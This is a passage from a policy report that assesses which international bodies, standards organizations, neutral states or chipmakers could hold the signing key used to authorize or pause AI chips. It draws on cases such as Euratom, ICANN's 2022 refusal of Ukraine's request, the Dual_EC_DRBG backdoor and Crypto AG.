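The treaty also lets the Commission punish a company by taking away its nuclear material or putting the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management for mistakenly shipping enriched uranium to the United States. The company challenged the decision in the Court of Justice, which upheld it in 1993, long after the four months had ended. Any short refusal to license chips would also be over before the court ruled.

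Euratom's inspectors work alongside the IAEA's under an agreement signed in 1973. The two share equipment and avoid duplicating work, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Institutions that sign chip authorizations could share inspectors in the same way, provided each judged the results for itself, since a mistake in a single shared report could mislead them all.

Euratom covers all civil nuclear material in France, while the IAEA can inspect only the facilities that France offers. Euratom exempts material for defence, and a European chip law would very likely exempt military data centres too.

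In the Euratom treaty, European governments explicitly gave Commission officials the power to interfere with companies in a strategic industry. The AI Office has no such power over chips. Britain was also able to leave Euratom in 2020 and set up its own inspections, but if the EU's public key were fixed in Britain's chips, the chips would still need the EU's signature after a similar withdrawal.

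### Regional bodies outside Europe

The African Union would represent 55 countries that have little say in most of the other schemes. Its commission in Addis Ababa has well over a thousand staff, but it cannot fine a company or order one to stop selling a product. The union's 2024 AI strategy is guidance, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect. Foreign donors pay for many of the union's programmes.

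The African Union's security record is also a worry. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the union denied it, but other governments would want the key kept elsewhere.

The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, is a more encouraging example. It declared an emergency over mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before the World Health Organization did. A technical body of the union can evidently act quickly even when its decision will cause alarm, although governments were free to ignore the advice that came with the declaration.

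ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, is weaker still as a regulator. It decides by consensus, its guide to AI governance is voluntary, and its secretariat in Jakarta has only a few hundred staff. Singapore's institute could do the technical work, but if ASEAN controlled a key by consensus, each of its 11 governments would have a veto. The Eurasian Economic Union's commission can make binding decisions, but it is based in Moscow and Russia is by far the union's largest member, so few governments outside the bloc would regard it as independent.

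The most promising model is ABACC, a joint inspection agency created in 1991 by Argentina and Brazil, which once had rival nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects alongside them. ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from the two governments. African or South-East Asian states that wanted a collective seat among the signers could copy it, with a short treaty and a small agency whose only job was to hold the key.

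## Standards bodies and the organizations that run the internet's shared registries

The candidates so far are governments or organizations that governments created. Private non-profits also coordinate technology across borders, and some have kept doing so through wars and sanctions. Some write technical standards, while others run services that people use every day. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, wrote the standard for signing the domain name system's records, but ICANN guards the root key and has to produce the signatures on time.

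AI chips would need both kinds of work. Standards bodies could define the format of a licence, how a chip counts its operations and how a laboratory tests the lock. But that work would not prepare them to guard a key, just as working on X.509 did not prepare the ITU to guard one.

| Identifier | Who wrote the standard | Who runs the register |
|---|---|---|
| Currency codes, such as EUR | ISO | SIX, a Swiss financial company |
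| Book numbers (ISBN) | ISO | An agency in London, with national agencies |
| Country codes, such as FR | ISO | ISO's own secretariat |
| Hardware addresses of network devices | IEEE | IEEE's registration authority |
| Internet addresses | IETF | ICANN and five regional registries |

### How ISO and IEC vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, each have one member per country. Some members, like China's, are government agencies, and others, like Germany's, are private associations. Taiwan does not belong to ISO.

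The two organizations have had a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, since 2017. About 40 countries are full participants, including the United States and China. Experts draft a standard and the countries then vote on it, usually over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the full participants that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do objections without technical reasons. If 30 full participants are the only voters, eight of them can block a draft that the other 22 support.

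A new standard typically takes about three years to develop. That is fast enough to settle the format of a licence, but too slow for a signer to use when deciding on a pause.

Companies can also influence the national votes. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to adopt its document format, and several countries became full participants shortly before the ballot. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support for joining the national committee and voting yes. Sweden's standards institute annulled its vote, officially because one company had voted twice. The format failed that ballot with 53% of the full participants in favour, then passed in 2008 with 75%. If national committees controlled an authorization key, a chipmaker would have far more reason than Microsoft did to recruit friendly members.

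ISO mostly avoids running services. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard for how companies should manage AI, but commercial auditors decide which companies to certify. ISO does keep the list of country codes, which ICANN uses to decide which places can have a domain such as .fr. ISO takes the names from the United Nations, so neither organization has to rule on what counts as a country.

### IEEE and the reviewers from Huawei

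The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an American professional society with members in most countries. In some of its standards projects, each engineer has a vote, and in others, each company or organization has one. For a standard to pass under either method, at least 75% of the voting group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Voters don't need a government to nominate them, so engineers from Taiwan's chip factories can vote.

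IEEE also sells manufacturers the prefixes for the hardware addresses of network devices. The usual prefix takes up half of a 48-bit address and leaves the manufacturer 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, numbers to assign. Per-chip licences would need a similar register, because each licence in Petrie's 2024 design contains the chip's identity number. IEEE could issue prefixes for AI chips with few additions to its current system. This would give it no power over the chips, since a device keeps working whatever happens to the register.

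IEEE's independence came into question in May 2019, after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology. IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Its lawyers worried about unpublished manuscripts, because American export controls generally exempt published information. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned their IEEE posts. IEEE asked the department for clarification and lifted the restrictions within a week.

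That was quick, but IEEE restricted its own members before anyone had established that the law required it. American companies were also unsure whether they could discuss standards at meetings that Huawei attended, and the department did not issue a rule allowing this until June 2020. A signer under American law could face similar doubts about issuing a licence for a Chinese data centre. A global signature would probably cause less trouble, because the signer would publish it for everyone.

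### A random number generator with a spare key

Few governments could check every detail of a chip lock themselves, so they would have to trust the people who wrote its standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has damaged that trust by promoting Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that ISO and IEC adopted in 2005 and NIST in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict, but a flaw in this generator let somebody predict them.

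The generator holds a secret number, s, and the standard supplies two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The generator multiplies Q by s to get its output, and multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the output point, sQ, by d to get sP. That gives them the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, so they may have to try up to 65,536 possibilities first, but a computer can do that quickly.

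Nobody can practically work out d from P and Q alone, but whoever picked the points could have chosen d first. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. NIST kept the generator in its standard and did not advise against using it until September 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the reports described an NSA programme costing $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

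In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software, which used the generator. They had replaced Q with their own point, so they could exploit the weakness without knowing the NSA's d. A secret way around a chip lock would carry the same risk, because someone other than the agency that asked for it might also use it.

### Two ciphers that ISO delegates turned down

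The NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in 2013 and asked ISO and IEC to standardize them. Delegates from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some cited Dual_EC_DRBG, and many wanted the agency to explain more fully how it had designed the ciphers. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 the ISO and IEC committee on security techniques dropped the rest.

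This is good evidence that national experts can resist a powerful member, even one whose government is their ally. They did so even though nobody had found a practical attack on the full ciphers. But later that year another ISO and IEC committee included both ciphers in its standards for radio tags. A government that wanted a particular design in AI chips could likewise try several committees until one agreed.

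### Where the seeds of the American curves came from

Another suspicion about the NSA, over a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, turned out to be wrong. Many systems use these curves for digital signatures. Petrie's main design for chip licences also uses elliptic-curve signatures, so the origin of such curves matters to a signer.

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the curves' equation as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The security of a curve depends partly on b. The designers calculated b by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash, a function whose result nobody can practically control. Anyone could repeat the calculation, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If the agency had secretly known a weakness that affected one curve in a billion,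 it could have tried billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve.

Jerry Solinas, who produced the seeds at the NSA, remembered hashing a humorous English sentence but could not remember its wording. He died in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that started from the date and time. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

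The answer leaves very little room for cheating. The NSA generated the seeds in 1997 and 1998, a span of about 63 million seconds. Even if it could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 usable curves from each, it would have had about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and Lange had described a hypothetical way to plant a weak curve with 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many choices. Valsorda concludes that 30 bits are too few for a deliberate backdoor. The calculation allows for the fact that the NSA also skipped roughly half the valid seeds, for a reason nobody has found.

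A few lines of notes in 1997 would have prevented decades of suspicion, some of which slowed the adoption of sound curves. A signer should therefore publish how it chose every number in its system, because it can't count on someone reconstructing the explanation 29 years later.

### How ICANN governs itself

ICANN is the strongest candidate in this group because it already runs a signing service. It is a non-profit corporation under Californian law, headquartered in Los Angeles. Companies, engineers, internet users and governments all take part in its work, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance.

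The board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, groups representing different parts of the internet pick seven, and the chief executive has the last seat. Serving government officials cannot be voting directors, and each of five world regions must have at least one director and no more than five. Governments advise the board through a committee. If they agree on their advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it.

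Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had to approve every change to the root of the domain name system. ICANN checked each request, the department authorized it, and Verisign carried it out. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up this role, and its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. Four US states sued to stop the change, but a federal judge refused to block it.

Five groups within ICANN, including the governments' committee, can now reject its budget, remove individual directors or dismiss the whole board. Dismissing the board takes the support of four groups, with no more than one objecting. People harmed by a decision can take it to independent arbitrators, whose rulings bind ICANN.

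Most of ICANN's income, roughly $150 million a year, comes from fees on domain names. A weekly signer would cost an estimated $5.5 million, less than 4% of that. ICANN earns nothing from chips, but it has no expertise in judging AI.

### Pressure from Washington, Sacramento and the courts

ICANN's record under American pressure is mixed. In 2005 it began negotiating a contract for .xxx, a domain for pornography. After thousands of Americans complained, a Commerce Department official asked it to delay, and in 2007 the board rejected the domain. Arbitrators ruled in 2010 that the rejection had broken ICANN's rules on neutral treatment. The board approved .xxx in 2011, while the department still had formal authority over the root.

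ICANN remained subject to American law after that authority ended. In 2020 the Internet Society, a non-profit, needed ICANN's consent to sell the organization that runs .org to an investment firm for $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged ICANN to refuse, and two weeks later it did. Many of .org's users also opposed the sale, so the board may have refused anyway. But other countries would notice that an elected California official has legal authority over ICANN.

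American courts have been more careful. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran tried to seize its .ir domain from ICANN, and an appeals court refused in 2016, partly because the seizure would have harmed everyone else who used the domain. Judges would have an even stronger reason for caution with an authorization key. But Congress could change the law, and ICANN would have to obey it.

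### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" (Fedorov, 2022). He wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, arrange the revocation of security certificates for websites on those domains, and shut down the root servers in Russia (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*).

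ICANN refused two days later. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks that requests come from authorized parties in the country concerned, and its policies don't let it unilaterally disconnect a country. TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet* reports that Marby also ruled out restricting access to parts of the internet "regardless of the provocations".

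Ukraine had separately asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russian internet addresses. *ICANN Response* (Curran, 2022) points to the registry's existing position on such disputes. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Internetnews.me, 2022) reports that the registry's board restated its neutrality.

ICANN refused in a week when Western governments were imposing sanctions on Russia, so granting the request would have been easier. Any country that feared losing the use of its AI chips in a political dispute should find the decision reassuring. It is weaker evidence that ICANN is independent of Washington, because the request came from Ukraine and American law did not require ICANN to grant it.

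### When a neutral body has to refuse

Marby also wrote that ICANN exists to make the internet work, and that nobody should use its coordinating role to stop the internet from working. If ICANN took the same attitude to AI chips, it would sign the authorizations every week whatever happened. It would almost never cause an unwanted stop, but it would not help bring about a pause.

The invented figures from the three-signer example show the effect. Suppose ICANN always signs and the other two signers behave as before.

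| Signing rule | Unwanted stop, per year | Failed pause, per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3, three ordinary signers | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 of 3, one always signs | 1 − 0.98² = 4.0% | 0.5² = 25% |
| 2 of 3, three ordinary signers | 0.12% | 50% |
| 2 of 3, one always signs | 0.02² = 0.04% | 1 − 0.5² = 75% |

If authorization requires all three signatures, a signer that always signs has no effect on the decision. If it requires only two of the three, that signer makes a pause much harder, because both of the others have to refuse.

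A neutral organization could still refuse to sign. Refusing a global signature would stop American and Chinese chips alike, so it would not take sides between countries, as removing Russia's domains would have. But ICANN avoids political judgments by following rules and lists that others have written, and nobody has written a rule for when AI has become too dangerous.

That habit would suit the alarm arrangement suggested for the Security Council. ICANN would check that an alarm was genuine and complete, much as it checks a request to change a country domain, and then withhold its signature. But ICANN's bylaws limit its mission to the internet's names, numbers and related parameters. Changing that limit would require a three-quarters vote of the board and approval from at least three of the five supervising groups, with no more than one objecting.

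ICANN is less suited to per-chip licences. It cancels the accreditation of companies that sell domain names when they break their contracts, so it could probably enforce a technical condition such as a location check. But a scheme against smuggling would require it to refuse licences based on who owned the chip or which country it was in, and it declined to make decisions of that kind in 2022.

### AFRINIC and a dispute over six million addresses

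AFRINIC, which ICANN recognized in 2005 as the internet address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, has a mission similar to RIPE NCC's. It is a company in Mauritius, and lawsuits by a single customer have kept it from governing itself normally for years.

Older-format internet addresses are scarce and therefore valuable. Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC gave 6,291,456 of them to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the Chinese businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. AFRINIC tried to take them back in 2021 because it believed the company had broken its agreement. Cloud Innovation obtained a court order blocking the recovery and had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that AFRINIC had no board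 from 2022 and that the litigation led to receivership, in which a court-appointed official runs the organization.

AFRINIC had weaknesses of its own. In 2019 investigators found that an insider had tampered with the records of millions of addresses. In June 2025 the receiver annulled its board election over suspicions about powers of attorney, at least one of which was unauthorized. According to ISPA (2025), the South African internet providers' association, the court then gave him until 30 September to hold another.

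ICANN could do little about this. It asked the Mauritian court to replace the committee that vetted the candidates, but the judge ruled that ICANN had no standing. Its new chief executive warned in Lindqvist (2025), *ICANN’s Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology*, that a member might be trying to capture AFRINIC for commercial gain. He reserved the right to review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for recognition, and complained that the receiver had not confirmed the state of the registry's backups.

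AFRINIC's members elected a board in September 2025, but the litigation continued. AFRINIC says Cloud Innovation has challenged the election, opposed the receiver's discharge and tried to stop new address allocations. It also says the lawsuits have cost AFRINIC millions of dollars. Cloud Innovation had petitioned in July 2025 to have AFRINIC dissolved, arguing that a court-supervised handover would protect the networks that depend on AFRINIC. The court let ICANN join that case in May 2026, according to AFRINIC (2026). Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* reports that AFRINIC's board chose a new chief executive in August but needed the receiver's consent.

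Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a full member of the company. Cloud Innovation says a court order of 11 June 2025 makes it a full member under company law, according to Nkosi (2026) in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*. That status could give it a say in choosing directors. AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation as only a "resource member", a customer with addresses. The dispute was still open in early December 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*.

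African networks stayed online throughout because their existing addresses kept working and the receiver approved new ones. Chips that need a new signature every week would stop working if the signatures stopped. If AFRINIC had been one of three signers under a 3-of-3 rule, a frozen bank account in Mauritius could have stopped AI chips everywhere. A receiver would presumably also have taken control of the hardware security module, along with the company's other property, and so decided whether to sign.

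ICANN and AFRINIC are both ordinary corporations, so national courts can control them. ICANN has been safer so far, partly because it has more money for lawyers and because no customer has managed to paralyse it. Legal immunities protect intergovernmental organizations such as the IAEA and ITU from most lawsuits of this kind. A private signer would need similar protection in its host country's law, and should not let chip owners become members who can elect its directors or petition to close it. In February 2027, the Mauritian court is expected to take up the petition to dissolve AFRINIC.

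## Neutral states and neutral organizations

A neutral country seems a suitable place for a signer, because its government should have less reason than Washington or Beijing to want control of the signature. But people call countries and organizations neutral for different reasons, and some kinds of neutrality carry no duty in a dispute about AI.

### What neutrality would bind a signer to do

Suppose the United States wants the world's AI chips to keep running, China wants a pause, and the two are not at war.

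Legal neutrality, as the Hague Conventions of 1907 define it, governs how a state behaves during other states' wars, so none of its duties applies to a peacetime dispute over chips. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, a neutral state must stay out of the fighting, defend itself, supply no mercenaries, keep belligerents from using its territory, and treat them equally when it exports war material. The department's *Neutrality Under Scrutiny in the Iraq Conflict* explains that these duties applied in 2003 because the invasion of Iraq was a war between states without express approval from the Security Council.

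If war broke out, the rule on equal treatment might require a Swiss signer to refuse per-chip licences to both armies' data centres. Switzerland applied this rule in 2022, when it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine because that would have favoured one side.

Everything beyond these duties is policy, which a government can change. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs calls neutrality "a means to an end" and an instrument for promoting Switzerland's interests.

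Non-alignment, which is looser still, means staying out of the great powers' military blocs. The Non-Aligned Movement, which began in Belgrade in 1961, has roughly 120 members, and they have no treaty duties to each other. A non-aligned signer could side with the United States one week and China the next.

An organization can also adopt its own rule of impartiality, as the Red Cross has. Such a rule guides its staff, but it doesn't help them decide when one great power wants a signature and the other wants a refusal, because either choice favors one of them. Like ICANN, the signer would need a separate rule for when to refuse.

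### Crypto AG

Governments have relied on a neutral country for their cryptography before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. Rodriguez, in *Operation RUBICON*, puts its customers at more than 120 states. From the 1950s its Swedish owner let American intelligence use the company, and in 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly became its joint owners. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, but the operation continued until 2018.

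The company exported both strong and weak machines. The weak ones sent and received messages normally, but the intelligence services could break their encryption with a realistic amount of work.

In February 2020 journalists published parts of a secret American history of the Crypto AG operation, and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, opened an inquiry. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), describes several occasions when Swiss officials came close to uncovering the operation.

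In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from abroad until 1982. The office found that the circuits did not match the manual, but it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, and the matter lapsed.

The police tried again in 1994. Iran had accused Hans Bühler, a Crypto sales engineer, of spying and detained him for nine months, and the company had dismissed him after his return. Officers questioned him and 20 other people connected with Crypto, but they could trace its ownership only to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and they gave up in 1995.

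The Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto and that some of its machines had weak encryption, and it set out to read the messages sent on them too. It nevertheless told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind the company. It later obtained the technical details with American consent.

The service and its successor told no defence minister until 2019. The American history claims that a Crypto director, who was also a member of parliament, told the minister in the 1990s. The former minister thought they had discussed the company but did not remember hearing who owned it, and the committee could not determine which account was correct. In 2017 the head of the intelligence service refused to accept a written note on the subject.

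The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto's activities, because the Swiss and American services had acted by agreement. It considered the cooperation lawful but thought ministers should have known about it. Switzerland also benefited. According to Swissinfo, a committee member called the eavesdropping a service to the country, especially during a hostage affair in Libya.

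Scholars disagree about whether this broke the law of neutrality. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly did, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel said the question mattered only if the authorities knew. The inquiry does not settle whether they did, since the intelligence service knew but its ministers apparently did not.

A neutral signer would be vulnerable to the same trick. If an intelligence service tampered with the signer's hardware security module so that it generated a predictable key, the service could work out the key and sign licences itself. The weekly signatures would look normal for years, and the fraud would matter only during a pause, when the service's country could keep its chips running. Buterin has suggested that chips should require proof that a signature is public. That would at least expose the forgery, though everyone else could then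 use the forged signature too.

Neutrality can even make the trick easier. The committee noted that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive cover for foreign intelligence services. Under Swiss law as of 2020, the Swiss intelligence service and a foreign one could still use a Swiss company together to gather information about other countries.

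The committee also concluded that the Swiss government could be sure of its own encryption equipment only if domestic companies developed and built it. By that reasoning, neither China nor the United States should trust a device just because it comes from Switzerland. They would have more reason to trust it if their own engineers picked devices at random from the signer's stock, took some apart and watched the signer create its key on one of the others.

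### Neutral institutions under sanctions

Swift, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions in over 200 countries. It calls itself neutral and says it has no authority to decide on sanctions. PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel* quotes Swift's refusal to respond to "individual calls and pressure" for disconnections.

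Swift does cut off banks when EU law requires it to. It disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 under an EU regulation, and reconnected many of them in 2016 after the EU took them off its list. On 12 March 2022, it cut off seven Russian entities, 11 days after the EU adopted a regulation requiring it to. Swift (2022) still described itself as "politically neutral" in the message announcing this. More disconnections followed that June and in 2025. According to DLA Piper (2022), Swift did not publish the minutes of the board meeting that decided on the first Russian ban.

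In these cases, a company obeyed the law of its home country, which a signer could predict and plan for. Swift's suspension of some Iranian banks in November 2018 is more worrying. The United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and was threatening Swift with sanctions. Swift suspended the banks even though the EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the renewed American measures. It called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system. A signer that relied on American suppliers or banks could come under similar pressure wherever it kept its key.

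Swift deals with each bank separately, so it resembles a per-chip signer. A government could order such a signer to stop licensing chips in a sanctioned country. Even with a global signature, lawyers might argue about whether publishing it provides a service to sanctioned companies.

Switzerland joined the sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* says that the country largely adopted the EU's measures and that neutrality allows this. Opponents forced a vote on a stricter definition of neutrality. It would have barred sanctions against countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against evasion, and curbed cooperation with NATO (Ruberry, *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*, 2026). On 27 September 2026, every canton and more than 70% of voters rejected it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative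 to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would continue to decide about sanctions case by case, so a signer there could not know in advance which sanctions the country would join.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which provides banking services to central banks, has more legal protection than Swift because a 1930 convention and an agreement with Switzerland give it immunities. But on 10 March 2022 it suspended Russia's central bank from all its services and meetings, as Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022) reports. Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022) quotes the BIS as saying it follows sanctions "as applicable" and will not be a way around them. The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, according to its *Bank for International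 Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*. Eight days before the suspension, ICANN had turned down Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia.

The BIS may have had little practical choice, because it does business in the currencies of countries that had frozen Russia's reserves. Its immunity from Swiss courts does little to reduce its dependence on those countries.

Ignoring politics has gone badly for the BIS as well. In March 1939, after Germany occupied Prague, the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank, acting under duress, ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order because it was formally valid. A signer that checked only whether its instructions were formally valid could make the same mistake.

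### The International Committee of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva has a stronger claim to neutrality than any bank. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, entitle it to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to offer its services to all sides in a conflict. It is legally a private Swiss association, governed by an assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens. The assembly chooses its own members, so no government appoints them, but because they are all Swiss it has poor geographic balance.

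Governments provide more than four-fifths of the ICRC's budget through voluntary contributions, and the United States has usually been the largest donor. For 2026 the ICRC planned to spend 1.8 billion Swiss francs, 17% less than the year before, and to cut about 2,900 jobs. Managing a key would cost well under 1% of that budget, but a donor angry about a refusal could punish the ICRC by cutting money for its work in war zones.

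The ICRC's security record is mixed. On 9 November 2021 intruders broke into its servers through an unpatched flaw, using code written specifically for those servers. They reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and families separated by war. The ICRC discovered the breach 70 days later, took the servers offline and published a frank account within a month. If it had been signing chip authorizations weekly, it would have issued ten signatures while the intruders were inside. However, a key in an offline hardware security module is much harder to reach than a database.

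The best reason not to ask the ICRC to hold a key is that doing so could damage its main work. Its delegates get into prisons because captors expect it to stay out of politics, and its principles forbid it to engage in political controversies. A disputed pause would be such a controversy. If the ICRC refused to sign for the military data centres of a government at war, that government could bar ICRC delegates from seeing prisoners.

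The ICRC's caution would also make a failed pause more likely. In October 1942 its members considered a public appeal about deportations and other wartime abuses. Philipp Etter, a member who was also Swiss president that year, argued against it, and they dropped the idea. The ICRC has since acknowledged that it failed the victims of the Holocaust.

### Which countries have taken sides over AI chips

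Several possible hosts have joined Pax Silica, an American coalition on AI supply chains. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined soon afterwards, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Singapore's digital ministry stressed that the founding declaration was non-binding (MDDI (2025)).

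On 15 November 2026 those nine countries and India signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies together, proposed five working groups and called themselves "aligned partners". In *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) describes the declaration as an effort against unauthorized transfers or misuse. India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE signed even though they belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

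*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". China would probably not accept any of them as a neutral signer.

The Gulf states would also lose a good deal of money in a long pause. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic, and the UAE and Qatar both want American chips for their data centres.

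Switzerland has kept more distance. It did not sign the November declaration, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) does not list it among the Pax Silica members in June. But it depends on American chips too. An American rule published in January 2025 and withdrawn that May would have capped Swiss imports while exempting 18 closer allies. Switzerland already hosts the ITU, ISO, IEC, ICRC and BIS, so if three of them held the keys, Swiss police could reach all three signers.

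Australia has a military alliance with the United States, so the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) proposes a different role for it, as a contributor to a multilateral verification body. The article concedes that Washington and Beijing would not trust Australia equally. But Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no leading AI developer to protect or to supply with a rival's secrets.

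The article's precedent is the treaty banning nuclear tests. In 1996 one state was blocking the text in talks that required consensus, so Australia took it directly to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could test, for example, whether electricity use reveals AI training. Its arms-control office and its AI safety institute do not yet work together on this, and the institute has only 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years.

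A middle power is probably better suited to verification than to signing. Other countries can check its measurements against their own, but if it doesn't sign, their chips stop whether or not they agree.

### Hosting a key and controlling it

A country could provide a signer with a building, electricity and guards but have no say in what it signs. Kazakhstan similarly stores the IAEA's uranium without deciding who may buy it, and Australia's monitoring stations send their data to an international organization in Vienna.

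The host country would still have some power. Swift was a Belgian company, but it kept copies of its payment records at a data centre in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from that centre, and the public learned of it only in 2006. In 2009 Swift changed its system to keep messages sent within Europe out of the centre.

The host state's power depends on how the signer divides up its key. Suppose a signer keeps one hardware security module in Switzerland and another in Singapore, each with the same key. Signing requires activation cards from any three of seven officers, who each live in a different country and keep their cards at home. The cards work at both sites.

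| Event | Can it produce a forced signature? | Can it stop the signatures? |
|---|---|---|
| One host seizes its module | No, it has no cards | No, the other site can sign |
| Both hosts seize their modules | No | Yes |
| One host detains three officers at a ceremony | Yes, if they give in | No, the other four can sign elsewhere |
| One government controls the signer's management | Yes, it can choose the officers | Yes |

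The host country poses the greatest risk during a ceremony, when the module and enough cards to unlock it are in one building. The officers could avoid meeting by using threshold signatures. No single country would then host the whole key, but each officer would need a secure device at home and protection from their own government.

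## Chipmakers and industry consortia, which hold such keys already

A signer in Geneva or Singapore would first have to get its public key into the world's AI chips. The companies that design the chips have been putting their own public keys in them for years. They are the only candidates that could start soon, but a pause would cost them more than it would cost any other candidate.

### Firmware keys and identity keys

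Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and manages its speed, power and memory. The maker signs each version with a private firmware key and permanently stores the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the chip. When the chip starts, a small unchangeable program checks the signature and won't load firmware that fails the check.

The maker also certifies chips as genuine, a process engineers call attestation. Each chip has its own private key, which should never leave the chip, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, a customer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with a summary of its firmware. The customer checks the chip's signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key.

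If the maker cancels a certificate, the chip keeps computing, but customers who insist on proof will no longer trust it. A per-chip signer would also need these certificates to distinguish real chips' requests from ones faked by software.

### From signing firmware to deciding whether a chip runs

Nvidia has already used signed firmware to limit the speed of chips that customers had bought. Its GTX 900 graphics cards, released in 2014, needed signed firmware to raise their clock speed. Nvidia didn't release that firmware to the volunteers who wrote a free driver, so cards using their driver stayed at their slow startup speed.

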